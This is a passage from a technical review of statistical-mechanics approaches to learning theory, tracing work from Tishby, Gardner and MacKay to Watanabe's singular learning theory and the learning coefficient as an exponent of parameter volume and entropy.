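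Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, then followed a whole ensemble of networks. Let $g$ be the probability that a network answers a random example correctly, and let $\rho(g)$ be the distribution of $g$ before learning. A network with ability $g$ survives $n$ examples with probability $g^n$, so the average ability of the survivors is roughly

$$G_n=\frac{\int g^{\,n+1}\rho(g)\,dg}{\int g^{\,n}\rho(g)\,dg}.$$

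The learning curve therefore depends only on $\rho$, an early form of the density of states, which they could compute before any training.

Naftali Tishby, Esther Levin and Sara Solla introduced the energy in 1989, and gave a fuller account in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990). They required that minimising the training error be the same as maximising the likelihood. The training error is a sum over examples, whereas the likelihood is a product, and the smooth functions that turn sums into products are exponentials. If $\epsilon(x,w)$ is the error on example $x$, the model must therefore be

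$$p(x|w)=\frac{e^{-\beta\epsilon(x,w)}}{z(\beta)}.$$

Multiplying over examples and applying Bayes' rule gives a Gibbs distribution over weights, with the total training error as energy. The argument holds for any number of examples and leaves $\beta$ free. With squared error, the model has Gaussian noise of variance $1/(2\beta)$, so the temperature is twice the noise variance. Each value of $\beta$ then gives an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different model, which partly answers LaMont and Wiggins's objection to exponents other than one. The normaliser $z$ must not depend on $w$, or it would alter the posterior. Squared error on real outputs meets this condition because the area under a Gaussian doesn't depend on where it is centred.

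Levin, Tishby and Solla wanted the probability of a correct prediction on a new example, which is the partition function for $n+1$ examples divided by the one for $n$. To average over datasets, they averaged the numerator and denominator separately, which physicists call the annealed approximation. The result has the same form as $G_n$, with the expected likelihood of a new example in place of $g$.

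Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, rederived the theory without statistical mechanics. Among all distributions over weights with a given average training error, they took the one closest to the prior in relative entropy. In this version $\beta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, determined by the training error at which the engineer stops. They tested the predictions on a network of 20 units that learned a one-dimensional density. At a training error of 0.01, the theory predicted an error on new data of about 0.017 for 40 samples and 0.019 for 20. Over 5,000 training runs with 40 samples, they found the prediction qualitatively right. The theory failed when there were fewer samples than units, and they had not tried it on models with more than about 50 parameters.

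The average prediction probability is a poor score, however. Suppose a learner has estimated a constant exactly from many noisy measurements and only has to choose $\beta$. The average probability density it assigns to the next measurement keeps rising as $\beta$ grows, so a learner that assumes no noise scores best, $\sqrt2$ times as high as one that assumes the correct noise level. The average logarithm of the same density is greatest at the correct noise level, which is a good reason to work with free energies instead.

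### Learning curves for large networks

A perceptron with $N$ weights classifies an input $x$ as yes or no by the sign of $w\cdot x$. In the standard problem, one perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, learns from the labeled examples. The energy is the number of mistakes the student makes on these examples. At zero temperature, the Gibbs distribution is uniform over the weight vectors that make no mistakes, so the partition function is the fraction of weight space consistent with the data. Elizabeth Gardner had computed such fractions in 1988 to find how many patterns a perceptron can store.

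Géza Györgyi and Tishby applied her method to learning in 1990. They let the number of weights $N$ and the number of examples $n$ go to infinity with $\alpha=n/N$ fixed, and found that the student's error falls as $0.625/\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is large. The $1/\alpha$ decay comes from a competition between entropy and energy. For spherically symmetric inputs, the error $\epsilon$ is the angle between student and teacher divided by $\pi$. The fraction of weight vectors within a small angle of the teacher shrinks roughly as the $N$th power of the angle, so the entropy per weight is $\log\epsilon$ plus a constant. A vector with error $\epsilon$ agrees with the teacher on all $n$ examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which gives an energy of about $\alpha\epsilon$ per weight. Entropy minus energy, $\log\epsilon-\alpha\epsilon$ up to a constant, is largest at $\epsilon=1/\alpha$.

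That is the annealed answer, and its constant is 60% too large. Györgyi and Tishby used the replica method, which extracts the average of $\log Z$ from averages of the powers $Z^k$ by extrapolating to $k=0$. For small errors, it changes the function to

$$\log\epsilon-1.60\,\alpha\epsilon,\qquad 1.60\approx-\sqrt\pi\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}H(u)\log H(u)\,du,$$

where $H(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $u$. The maximum moves to $0.625/\alpha$.

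The free energy grows like $N\log n$, and the coefficient $N$ is twice the regular value of $N/2$. This is because a single mistake rules out a weight vector, and the chance of a mistake grows in proportion to the vector's angle from the teacher instead of the square of that angle. Watanabe's bound $\lambda\le d/2$ does not apply, because his conditions exclude infinite log density ratios, and the ratio is infinite wherever a deterministic student disagrees with the teacher.

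Manfred Opper and David Haussler obtained the smaller constant, $0.442/\alpha$, in 1991. Both constants refer to the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new random input, as in Opper and Kinzel's *Statistical Mechanics of Generalization* (1996). They differ because Györgyi and Tishby's student is one weight vector drawn at random from those consistent with the examples, while Opper and Haussler's takes a majority vote of all of them, which is the best a Bayesian can do. At ten examples per weight, the formulas give errors of about 6.3% for the random student and 4.4% for the majority vote.

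The ratio of the constants is $\sqrt2$. In this limit, nearly all pairs of consistent vectors have the same cosine $R$ between them, and the teacher is a typical member of the set. The vote acts like a single perceptron pointing along the average of the set, whose cosine with the teacher is $\sqrt R$. When $R=1-\delta$ and $\delta$ is small, the random student's angle from the teacher is $\sqrt{2\delta}$ and the vote's is $\sqrt\delta$. Opper and Haussler found the same limiting factor for noisy training examples in *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991). For noiseless rules drawn from the prior, voting can reduce the error by at most a factor of two, because if a fraction $p$ of the posterior votes yes, a random member errs with probability $2p(1-p)$ and the majority with probability $\min(p,1-p)$.

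Replica calculations can give wrong results when the task has noise. Uezu and Kabashima (1996), in *Asymptotic behaviour in learning from stochastic examples*, report that Györgyi and Tishby's exponent for a noisy problem conflicts with the one Kabashima and Shinomoto derived for a single parameter. The simplest replica calculation treats all $k$ copies of the system as interchangeable, and relaxing that assumption in the mildest way removed the conflict.

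Temperature can also be a property of training. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks* and then *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992), Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung assumed that training is noisy and settles into a Gibbs distribution whose temperature $T$ measures the noise. The energy is again the total training error, and $N$ and $n$ grow together. They also studied a limit in which $T$ and $\alpha$ both go to infinity with $\alpha/T$ fixed. The randomness of the sample then averages out, so the two temperatures of the previous section agree.

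In that limit the typical error minimises $(\alpha/T)\epsilon-s(\epsilon)$, where $s$ is the entropy per weight. If the weights are continuous and the error is a smooth function with one quadratic minimum at zero, $s$ is $\tfrac12\log\epsilon$ plus a constant, so $\epsilon=T/(2\alpha)$. If the weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$, the error can drop suddenly to zero. Seung and colleagues found that the high-temperature and annealed approximations generally fail for rules that the network cannot represent. For such rules, raising the temperature does not always increase the error.

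Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, turned part of this into theorems. Suppose there are $e^{Ns(\epsilon)}$ hypotheses with error $\epsilon$. The expected number that survive $n=\alpha N$ examples is

$$e^{N[s(\epsilon)+\alpha\log(1-\epsilon)]}.$$

If the bracket is negative for every error above some $\epsilon^*$, then with probability approaching one, no hypothesis with error above $\epsilon^*$ is consistent with the training data. The bound therefore holds for any algorithm that picks a consistent hypothesis. The energy per weight is $-\alpha\log(1-\epsilon)$. The calculation is closely related to the annealed one, but as an upper bound it needs no approximation, because the expected number of consistent hypotheses with error above $\epsilon^*$ is at least the probability that any exist.

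For weights of $\pm1$, $\binom Nj$ hypotheses are at distance $j$ from the teacher, meaning that they differ from it in $j$ weights. The entropy and energy curves last meet at $\alpha=1.448$, where the error is about 26%, and above that value only the teacher remains. The replica calculation gives 1.245 for the true transition. No method can identify every teacher with $\alpha$ below one, because each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit and the teacher has $N$ bits. Standard bounds that use only the size of the class, or its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how flexible the class is), require $N^{3/2}$ examples instead of a multiple of $N$.

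Haussler and colleagues also showed how much the target rule matters. For conjunctions of $N$ binary variables, a student learns the always-true rule in a sharp transition after about $\log_2N$ examples, but approaches the always-false rule only gradually. Their theory applies to finite classes, and the user must supply $s(\epsilon)$, which depends on the distribution of inputs. They avoided the replica method because nobody had justified the exchange of limits it requires. In 2019, Jean Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formulas for a family of teacher–student problems that includes the perceptron.

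### Choosing a model when the number of parameters is fixed

David MacKay used the evidence for practical decisions about networks in two papers of 1992, *Bayesian Interpolation* and *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*. His energy has two parts,

$$M(w)=\beta E_D(w)+\eta E_W(w),$$

where $E_D$ is half the sum of squared errors, $E_W$ is half the sum of squared weights, and $\eta$ is the strength of weight decay (MacKay calls it $\alpha$). There are thus two inverse temperatures, one for the noise and one for the prior, and changing $\beta$ leaves the prior alone. MacKay approximated the posterior near each minimum of $M$ by a Gaussian, which is accurate when there are enough data for the number of parameters. The evidence is then the best-fit likelihood times an Occam factor, which for one parameter is roughly the posterior width divided by the prior width. Choosing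 $\beta$ and $\eta$ to maximise the evidence sets the weight decay without a validation set.

MacKay found that the evidence at first correlated poorly with test error on data from a simulated robot arm. The correlation improved when he gave different groups of weights their own decay rates. He took the initial failure as a sign that the prior was wrong for the problem. This is a reasonable use of the evidence, but it also shows that the evidence's ranking of networks depends on the prior.

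In *Four Types of Learning Curves* (1992), Shun-ichi Amari, Naotake Fujita and Shigeru Shinomoto studied how the error, defined as the probability of a wrong answer on the next example, changes as the number of examples $n$ grows. Their analysis covers any learning machine with a fixed number $d$ of parameters. They used the Bayesian posterior, so the energy is the negative log-likelihood and the temperature is one. They also made the annealed approximation.

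| Machine | Teacher | Error for large $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one correct parameter | Noiseless | $\propto1/n$ |
| Deterministic, correct parameters fill a positive volume | Noiseless | $\propto1/n^2$ |
| Deterministic | Noisy | $\propto1/\sqrt n$ |
| Stochastic | Noisy | a constant plus a term $\propto1/n$ |

The noiseless rows follow from the formula for $G_n$. If the prior mass of parameters with error below $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^\kappa$, the average partition function falls as $n^{-\kappa}$ and the error as $\kappa/n$. If only one parameter is correct and the error grows in proportion to distance from it, $\kappa=d$. If a positive volume of parameters is correct, the average partition function approaches a constant, with a correction of order $1/n$ from parameters just outside that volume. This correction changes by order $1/n^2$ when $n$ rises by one, and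 the error comes from that change.

In *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, a January 1996 preprint published in 1997, Balasubramanian used the temperature $1/n$, which LaMont and Wiggins later adopted. He defined the energy as the average negative log-likelihood, and the data correspond to impurities in a disordered material. He wanted to compare parametric families by their evidence, in terms familiar to physicists.

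He began with the prior. A uniform density over parameters depends on the coordinates, so he asked for a uniform density over distributions, counting two as the same if $n$ data points cannot reliably tell them apart. By Stein's lemma, a standard result on hypothesis testing, the parameters that are hard to tell from $w$ are those whose divergence from it is at most of order $1/n$. They fill a volume proportional to $n^{-d/2}/\sqrt{\det J(w)}$, where $J$ is the Fisher information matrix. He gave each such volume equal weight and let $n$ go to infinity, which produces a prior proportional to $\sqrt{\det J}$, known as Jeffreys' prior.

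Expanding the integral at low temperature around the best-fitting parameter $\hat w$ gives

$$F_n=nL_n(\hat w)+\frac d2\log n-\frac12\log\frac{\det J(\hat w)}{\det I}+\log\frac{V}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}+O(1/n),$$

where $I$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_n$ at $\hat w$ and $V=\int\sqrt{\det J(w)}\,dw$. The earlier example of ten coin tosses with seven heads shows the size of each term. For a coin, $V=\pi$.

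| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $nL_n(\hat w)$ | Accuracy of the best fit | 6.11 |
| $\frac d2\log n$ | Number of parameters | 1.15 |
| $-\frac12\log(\det J/\det I)$ | Sensitivity to the exact parameter | 0 |
| $\log V-\frac d2\log2\pi$ | Volume of the family in the space of distributions | 0.23 |

The sum is 7.49, and the exact free energy under Jeffreys' prior is 7.51. The second and fourth terms together are, up to a constant, the logarithm of the number of distributions in the family that $n$ data points can distinguish. This is a precise version of Occam's razor, because a family with more such distributions gets a larger penalty in the free energy. The third term is smaller when more of these distributions fit the data almost as well as the best one. It tends to zero as $n$ grows if the family contains the true distribution, so it matters mainly for small samples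 and for families that don't contain the true distribution.

Balasubramanian also removed the noise by replacing the empirical loss in the integral with $K$, and called the result the razor of the model. He described this as the quenched approximation, although the usual quenched average is the mean of $\log Z$ over datasets. In the Gaussian example with 99 data points, minus the logarithm of the razor is 2.30, while the average normalised free energy is 1.81. He expected phase transitions in which simple, robust solutions dominate at small $n$ and more accurate ones at large $n$, but left the examples to later work.

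### The exponent for singular models

The results in all of the works above depend, in some form, on how much of parameter space is nearly optimal. The last column of the table lists each work's assumption about the prior mass of parameters whose error, or divergence from the truth, is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum.

| Work | Energy | Temperature | Limit | Prior mass within $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
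| Levin, Tishby and Solla | Training error | Set by the noise | None | Left as an integral |
| Györgyi and Tishby | Training mistakes | Zero | $n,N\to\infty$ together | $\epsilon^N$ |
| Seung and colleagues, smooth case | Training error | Training noise | $n,N\to\infty$ together | $\epsilon^{N/2}$ |
| Haussler and colleagues | $-n\log(1-\epsilon)$ | Zero | $n$ and class size $\to\infty$ together | Supplied by the user |
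| MacKay | Squared error and weight decay | One for each part | Gaussian approximation | $\epsilon^{d/2}$ |
| Amari and colleagues, noiseless case | Negative log-likelihood | One | $n\to\infty$ | $\epsilon^d$, or a positive constant |
| Balasubramanian | Average loss | $1/n$ | $n\to\infty$ | $\epsilon^{d/2}$ |

In a singular model, the optimal parameters can form a curve or a cross, which is larger than a point but has zero volume. Amari and colleagues' classification does not include this case. The physicists' methods could handle particular networks whose symmetries produce such sets, but only one architecture at a time and in the limit of infinite size. They did not give a general formula for a network with a fixed number of weights.

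Balasubramanian noticed the problem of degenerate directions and wrote that they are especially likely when the truth is outside the family. They also occur when the truth is inside it, as in the regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$ with zero slope. There the determinant of the Fisher information is zero at every parameter, so Jeffreys' prior does not exist. To evaluate the integral, he proposed the physicists' method of collective coordinates, which separates the flat directions from the rest, does a Gaussian integral over the rest, and multiplies by the volume along the flat directions.

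Try this on the regression, with a uniform prior on the square $[-1,1]^2$ and the noise-free energy $\tfrac n2a^2b^2$. By symmetry, one quadrant is enough. Along the arm $b=0$, the Gaussian integral over $b$ gives $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}/a$. The remaining integral of $1/a$ diverges at the crossing point, so the method breaks down exactly where the model is most singular. The Gaussian approximation is only valid while $a$ is larger than about $n^{-1/2}$. Stopping there gives

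$$Z\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}\int_{n^{-1/2}}^{1}\frac{da}{a}=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}\cdot\frac12\log n .$$

The negative logarithm of this is $\tfrac12\log n-\log\log n$ plus a constant, which agrees with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. Choosing the cutoff by hand works here because the energy is already a product of powers. For most networks the energy is a complicated polynomial or power series, and nobody can guess the cutoff.

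Watanabe solved the general problem in a series of papers from 1999 to 2001, including *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) and *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001). He used a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka had proved in 1964, resolution of singularities, which guarantees coordinates in which $K$ is locally a product of powers times a factor that never vanishes. Then he studied the function

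$$\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

The function $\zeta(z)$ is finite when $z$ is positive and extends to negative $z$ except at isolated poles. The pole nearest zero is at $z=-\lambda$ and has order $m$. For the regression, $\zeta(z)=2^{-z}/(2z+1)^2$, which has a double pole at $-\tfrac12$.

An ordinary bowl, $K=\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$, illustrates the change of coordinates. Substituting $b=ac$ turns it into $\tfrac12a^2(1+c^2)$ and multiplies the area element by $|a|$. The integral of $|a|^{2z+1}$ has its pole at $z=-1$, so $\lambda=1$, which is half the number of parameters. Harder singularities may need many successive substitutions.

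In the 2001 paper, Watanabe proved his formula for the free energy averaged over datasets, assuming the model can represent the truth. He also proved the bound $\lambda\le d/2$. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a given model can take a long time. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe did not publish the values of $\lambda$ for reduced-rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer, until 2005.

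## Learning coefficient as an exponent of volume and as entropy

The learning curves and penalties of the early theories all depended on how much prior mass is close to optimal. For any model this mass is a function of the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and its derivative is the density of states:

$$\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)=\int_{K(w)<\varepsilon}\varphi(w)\,dw,\qquad \rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon).$$

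$\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ is the probability that a parameter drawn from the prior has an excess loss below $\varepsilon$. Under Watanabe's conditions, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero,

$$\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c>0$, and this law can serve as the definition of $\lambda$ and $m$. Lau and colleagues restrict it to a small ball around one minimum of the loss and call the resulting exponent the local learning coefficient.

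### Three losses on a square

Let the prior be uniform on the square $[-1,1]^2$, which has area 4. For the bowl $K=a^2+b^2$, the parameters with $K<\varepsilon$ fill a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)=\pi\varepsilon/4$ for $\varepsilon\le1$.

For the cross $K=a^2b^2$, the condition is $|b|<\sqrt\varepsilon/|a|$. If $|a|<\sqrt\varepsilon$, every $b$ in the square qualifies, which contributes $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to the prior mass. For larger $|a|$, only a fraction $\sqrt\varepsilon/|a|$ of the values of $b$ qualifies, and integrating that fraction from $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to 1 contributes $\tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The example in the third row of the table comes from Lau and colleagues.

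| $K$ | $\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ | $\rho(\varepsilon)$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | $\mathrm{Vol}(10^{-4})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon/4$ | $\pi/4$ | 1 | 1 | 0.00008 |
| $a^2b^2$ | $\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)$ | $\dfrac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{4\sqrt\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 |
| $a^2b^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $\tfrac12\left(\varepsilon^{-3/4}-\varepsilon^{-1/2}\right)$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.19 |

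All three models have two parameters, but at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ the prior puts about 700 times as much mass on nearly optimal parameters in the cross as in the bowl. The bowl's density of states is constant, like that of the harmonic oscillator, whose energy is also a sum of two squares. The other two densities diverge as the loss approaches zero.

Lau and colleagues also express the exponent in bits. Specifying the set $K<\varepsilon$ takes $-\log_2\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ bits. At $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, this is 13.6 bits for the bowl and 4.2 for the cross. When $m=1$ and $\varepsilon$ is already small, halving $\varepsilon$ adds $\lambda$ bits. In a regular model, the loss grows as the square of the distance from the optimum, so each halving adds half a bit per parameter.

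### Why the volume follows this law

Resolution of singularities replaces $w$ with local coordinates $u$ in which the loss is a monomial and the prior, including the factor from the change of variables, is nearly one:

$$K=u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d},\qquad \varphi(w)\,dw=b(u)\,|u_1|^{h_1}\cdots|u_d|^{h_d}\,du .$$

The exponents are whole numbers. The function $b(u)$ is positive and bounded, so it can only change the constant $c$.

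Suppose that each $u_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and ignore $b$. The density of $u_j$ is then proportional to $u_j^{h_j}$, and the quantity $s_j=-\log u_j^{2k_j}$ has an exponential distribution with rate

$$\lambda_j=\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}.$$

Since $K$ is a product, $-\log K$ is the sum of these independent variables, and $\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ is the probability that the sum exceeds $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The variable with the smallest rate dominates the tail of the sum, which gives the factor $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ with $\lambda$ the smallest $\lambda_j$. If $m$ variables share the smallest rate, the tail also has a polynomial factor of degree $m-1$ in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A coordinate with $k_j=0$ does not affect the loss and contributes nothing to the sum.

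The volume for the cross can be computed without changing coordinates. Each of $|a|$ and $|b|$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, so $-\log K$ is a sum of two independent exponential variables with rate ½. The probability that this sum exceeds $s$ is $e^{-s/2}(1+s/2)$, and setting $s=\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gives the entry in the table. For $a^2b^4$ the rates are ½ and ¼, so the smaller rate alone sets the leading exponent, and there is no logarithmic factor.

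In general, several coordinate patches are needed to cover the optimal set. Their contributions add, so the smallest exponent over all patches determines $\lambda$, and the largest number of ties among the patches that attain it determines $m$. A given $K$ has infinitely many resolutions. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that $\lambda$ and $m$ are the same for all of them. This follows because $\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ is defined without using a resolution. The formula for $\lambda_j$ also implies that $\lambda$ is rational.

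Algebraic geometers studied this exponent long before statisticians used it, but mostly over the complex numbers. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, points out that the real exponent can exceed one, while the complex exponent cannot. For example, the sum of $d$ real squares vanishes only at a point and has real exponent $d/2$, which exceeds one when $d > 2$. Over the complex numbers, $a^2+b^2$ factors into $(a+ib)(a-ib)$ and vanishes along two lines.

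Aoyagi gives the exponent for linear networks of any depth. Suppose the network multiplies its input by $L$ matrices, each $H\times H$, without bias terms, and the true map is zero. For $L=2$ and $H=1$, this is the regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$, and her formula gives $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. For $H=100$, it gives the following values:

| Layers | Parameters | $d/2$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
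| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 |

The single layer is a regular model. The deeper network has ten times as many parameters, but its $\lambda$ is a little over half that of the single layer, because a product of matrices can be close to zero in many more ways than a single matrix can.

### From volume to free energy

Leave out the noise for the moment, so that the normalised evidence is $\int\varphi(w)e^{-nK(w)}dw$. All parameters with the same loss have the same exponential factor, so they can be grouped by their loss:

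$$\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-nK(w)}dw=\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

The right-hand side is the Laplace transform of the density of states. Physicists obtain a partition function from energy levels in the same way. Integrating by parts and substituting $t=n\varepsilon$ turns it into

$$n\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon=\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,\mathrm{Vol}(t/n)\,dt .$$

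The factor $e^{-t}$ makes large values of $t$ irrelevant, so for large $n$ only losses of order $1/n$ contribute. There the volume law gives

$$\mathrm{Vol}(t/n)\approx c\,t^\lambda n^{-\lambda}(\log n-\log t)^{m-1}.$$

As $n$ grows, $\log t$ becomes negligible beside $\log n$. The remaining integral of $t^\lambda e^{-t}$ is the gamma function $\Gamma(\lambda+1)$, so the normalised evidence is approximately $c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Its negative logarithm is

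$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n-\log\!\big(c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\big).$$

Up to a constant factor, the evidence is therefore the prior mass of parameters whose loss is below $1/n$. Levine interprets the penalty $\tfrac d2\log n$ for regular models as minus the logarithm of the prior volume of the small ball where the posterior concentrates.

Real data add the noise term described earlier, which is of order $\sqrt{nK}$. If $t = nK$, the exponential factor in Aoyagi's version of the integral is $e^{-t+\sqrt t\,\xi_n}$, where $\xi_n$ is a random function of order one. The noise changes the value of the integral over $t$, but the factor $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ stays outside it, so the randomness of the data affects only the bounded remainder in Watanabe's formula.

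Convergence to the constant term can be slow when $m>1$. For the cross without noise, the exact normalised free energy exceeds $\tfrac12\log n-\log\log n$ by 0.56 at a thousand data points and by 0.68 at a million. This difference tends to 0.81, with an error that shrinks only as $1/\log n$.

Watanabe's zeta function is a third description of the same density. Grouping by loss again gives $\zeta(z)=\int\varepsilon^z\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$, so its values at whole numbers are the moments of $\rho$. For the cross, the factor $\varepsilon^{-1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the density produces the double pole at $-\tfrac12$. In physics, *Heat kernel-zeta function relationship coming from the classical moment problem* relates a system's zeta function to its density of states, whose Laplace transform is called the heat kernel.

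### The sign of the entropy

Boltzmann defined the entropy of a macrostate, a coarse description such as "energy below $E$", as the logarithm of the number of microstates that fit it. If the macrostate is "excess loss below $\varepsilon$", its entropy is $\log\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$. Since $\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ is a fraction, this entropy is at most zero, and it falls towards minus infinity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

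Some physicists define entropy as $\log\rho$ instead of $\log\mathrm{Vol}$. The two agree closely in a body with very many particles, but not in a small learning problem. For the cross, $\rho$ decreases as the loss rises, so $\log\rho$ gives a negative temperature. $\log\mathrm{Vol}$ never decreases, and when $m=1$ its slope is $\lambda/\varepsilon$, which equals the inverse temperature $n$ at $\varepsilon=\lambda/n$.

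The entropy of the posterior relative to the prior follows from the identity relating free energy, average energy and divergence. The table applies this identity to the two noise-free examples at $n=1000$.

| | Bowl | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised free energy | 7.15 | 2.09 |
| Average energy | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Entropy, $-\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior},\text{prior})$ | $-6.15$ | $-1.70$ |

The average energy stays bounded (it tends to $\lambda$), so the growing part of the free energy is all entropy:

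$$S\approx-\lambda\log n+(m-1)\log\log n .$$

At temperature one, $F=U-S$, so the $-\lambda\log n$ term in the entropy becomes the $+\lambda\log n$ of Watanabe's formula. This term is the increase in free energy from confining the parameters to a small part of the prior. A smaller $\lambda$ means a higher entropy and a region with more prior mass. An entropy of $-1.70$ corresponds to a region holding 18% of the prior mass, and one of $-6.15$ to a region holding 0.2%.

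The sign is easy to get wrong. *A short ‘derivation’ of Watanabe’s Free Energy Formula*, an informal post that treats the neighbourhoods of minima as macrostates, at first had the wrong signs in its last step because the author took the logarithm instead of its negative. A reader pointed out the error. Lau and colleagues describe inference as a competition between energy and entropy, and equate the entropy with the Occam factor. This is correct if the entropy is the logarithm of the Occam factor, in which case $\lambda\log n$ is minus the entropy.

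### What the prior and the coordinates change

Kurumadani defines the learning coefficient for a model, a true distribution and a prior together, but in practice the prior often has no effect on it. Aoyagi proves this by noting that near an optimal parameter where the prior is positive, the prior lies between two positive constants, so replacing it with a uniform one changes the relevant integrals by bounded factors. The replacement does change the constant $c$, and therefore the bounded part of the free energy.

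A prior that vanishes on the optimal set can raise the learning coefficient. On the cross, replacing the uniform prior density with $|ab|$ raises both values of $h_j$ from 0 to 1 and both rates from ½ to 1. $\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ becomes $\varepsilon(1+\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$, which is 0.001 at $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, compared with 0.056 under the uniform prior.

The learning coefficient also depends on the region of allowed parameters, which *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) includes in the definition. If the parameters of the bowl are confined to the cusp $|b|\le a^2$ with $0\le a\le1$, the mass near the origin falls as $\varepsilon^{3/2}$. So $\lambda=\tfrac32$, which exceeds $d/2=1$ even though the prior is positive at the optimum. The bound $\lambda\le d/2$ requires an optimal parameter in the interior of the region.

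$\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ is the probability of an event, so it does not change if the prior is transformed along with the parameters. For example, replacing $ab$ with the single slope $c$ changes the loss from $a^2b^2$, which is zero on a cross, to the parabola $c^2$. This moves the singularity from the loss to the prior, and the transformed prior still gives the region $c^2<\varepsilon$ a mass of exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon)$.

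Lau and colleagues measure plain volume, which changes with the coordinates because using it amounts to choosing a new uniform prior in each coordinate system. They prove that $\lambda$ and $m$ stay the same if the change of coordinates is smooth and has a smooth inverse, since it then stretches volumes near the optimum by a factor between two positive constants. This can fail if the inverse is not smooth. The substitution $w=t^3$ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse is not smooth at 0, and the normal mean model has $\lambda=\tfrac12$ under a uniform prior on $w$ and $\lambda=\tfrac16$ under a uniform prior on $t$.

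### Why "configurational entropy" is a risky name

Glass physicists already use "configurational entropy" for a quantity different from $\log\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$, though the name seems natural here because a parameter vector is a configuration of the model.

The particles of a glass are stuck in one of many disordered arrangements and vibrate around it. Each arrangement is metastable, meaning it lasts a long time but is not the state of lowest free energy. *Theory of the Structural Glass Transition* (2015) splits the total entropy into a vibrational part, for the motion around one arrangement, and a configurational part, which counts the metastable arrangements.

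*Following the evolution of metastable glassy states under external perturbations* (2016) explains that the number of metastable states is the number of configurations available to the liquid divided by the number that the glass visits while vibrating around one structure. The logarithm of this number is the liquid's entropy minus the vibrational entropy, which experimenters can approximate with the crystal's entropy. *On the Number of Metastable States in a Stripe Glass* calculates the same difference theoretically. In some models of disordered magnets, physicists can count the metastable states directly, and they call the logarithm of that number the complexity.

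Both uses of the phrase refer to arrangements of a system, but glass physicists first remove the small motions within each arrangement. In a learning problem, $\lambda$ measures those motions. Around one isolated solution, $-\lambda\log n$ corresponds to the *vibrational* entropy, since it describes how far the parameters can move before the loss exceeds about $1/n$.

The number of separate solutions affects the free energy through a term other than the one containing $\lambda$. A layer of 100 distinct hidden units has $100!$ equivalent orderings, each with its own copy of every solution. With a prior that treats the units alike, these copies lower the free energy by $\log 100!\approx364$. This amount is far from small, but it does not grow with $n$, so it belongs to the bounded remainder in Watanabe's formula. $\log\mathrm{Vol}(\varepsilon)$ includes both the number of solutions and the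 flatness around them. Calling it configurational entropy can lead readers to mistake a small $\lambda$ for a large number of solutions, when a single solution with flat surroundings can produce it.

### Counting programs

Counting programs, weighted by their length, does lead back to $\lambda$. The Solomonoff distribution assigns to a binary string $z$ the probability $M(z)$ that a universal computer fed random bits produces an output that begins with $z$. Equivalently, $M(z)$ is the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over the programs that produce $z$, where $\ell$ is a program's length in bits, so strings with many short programs are probable.

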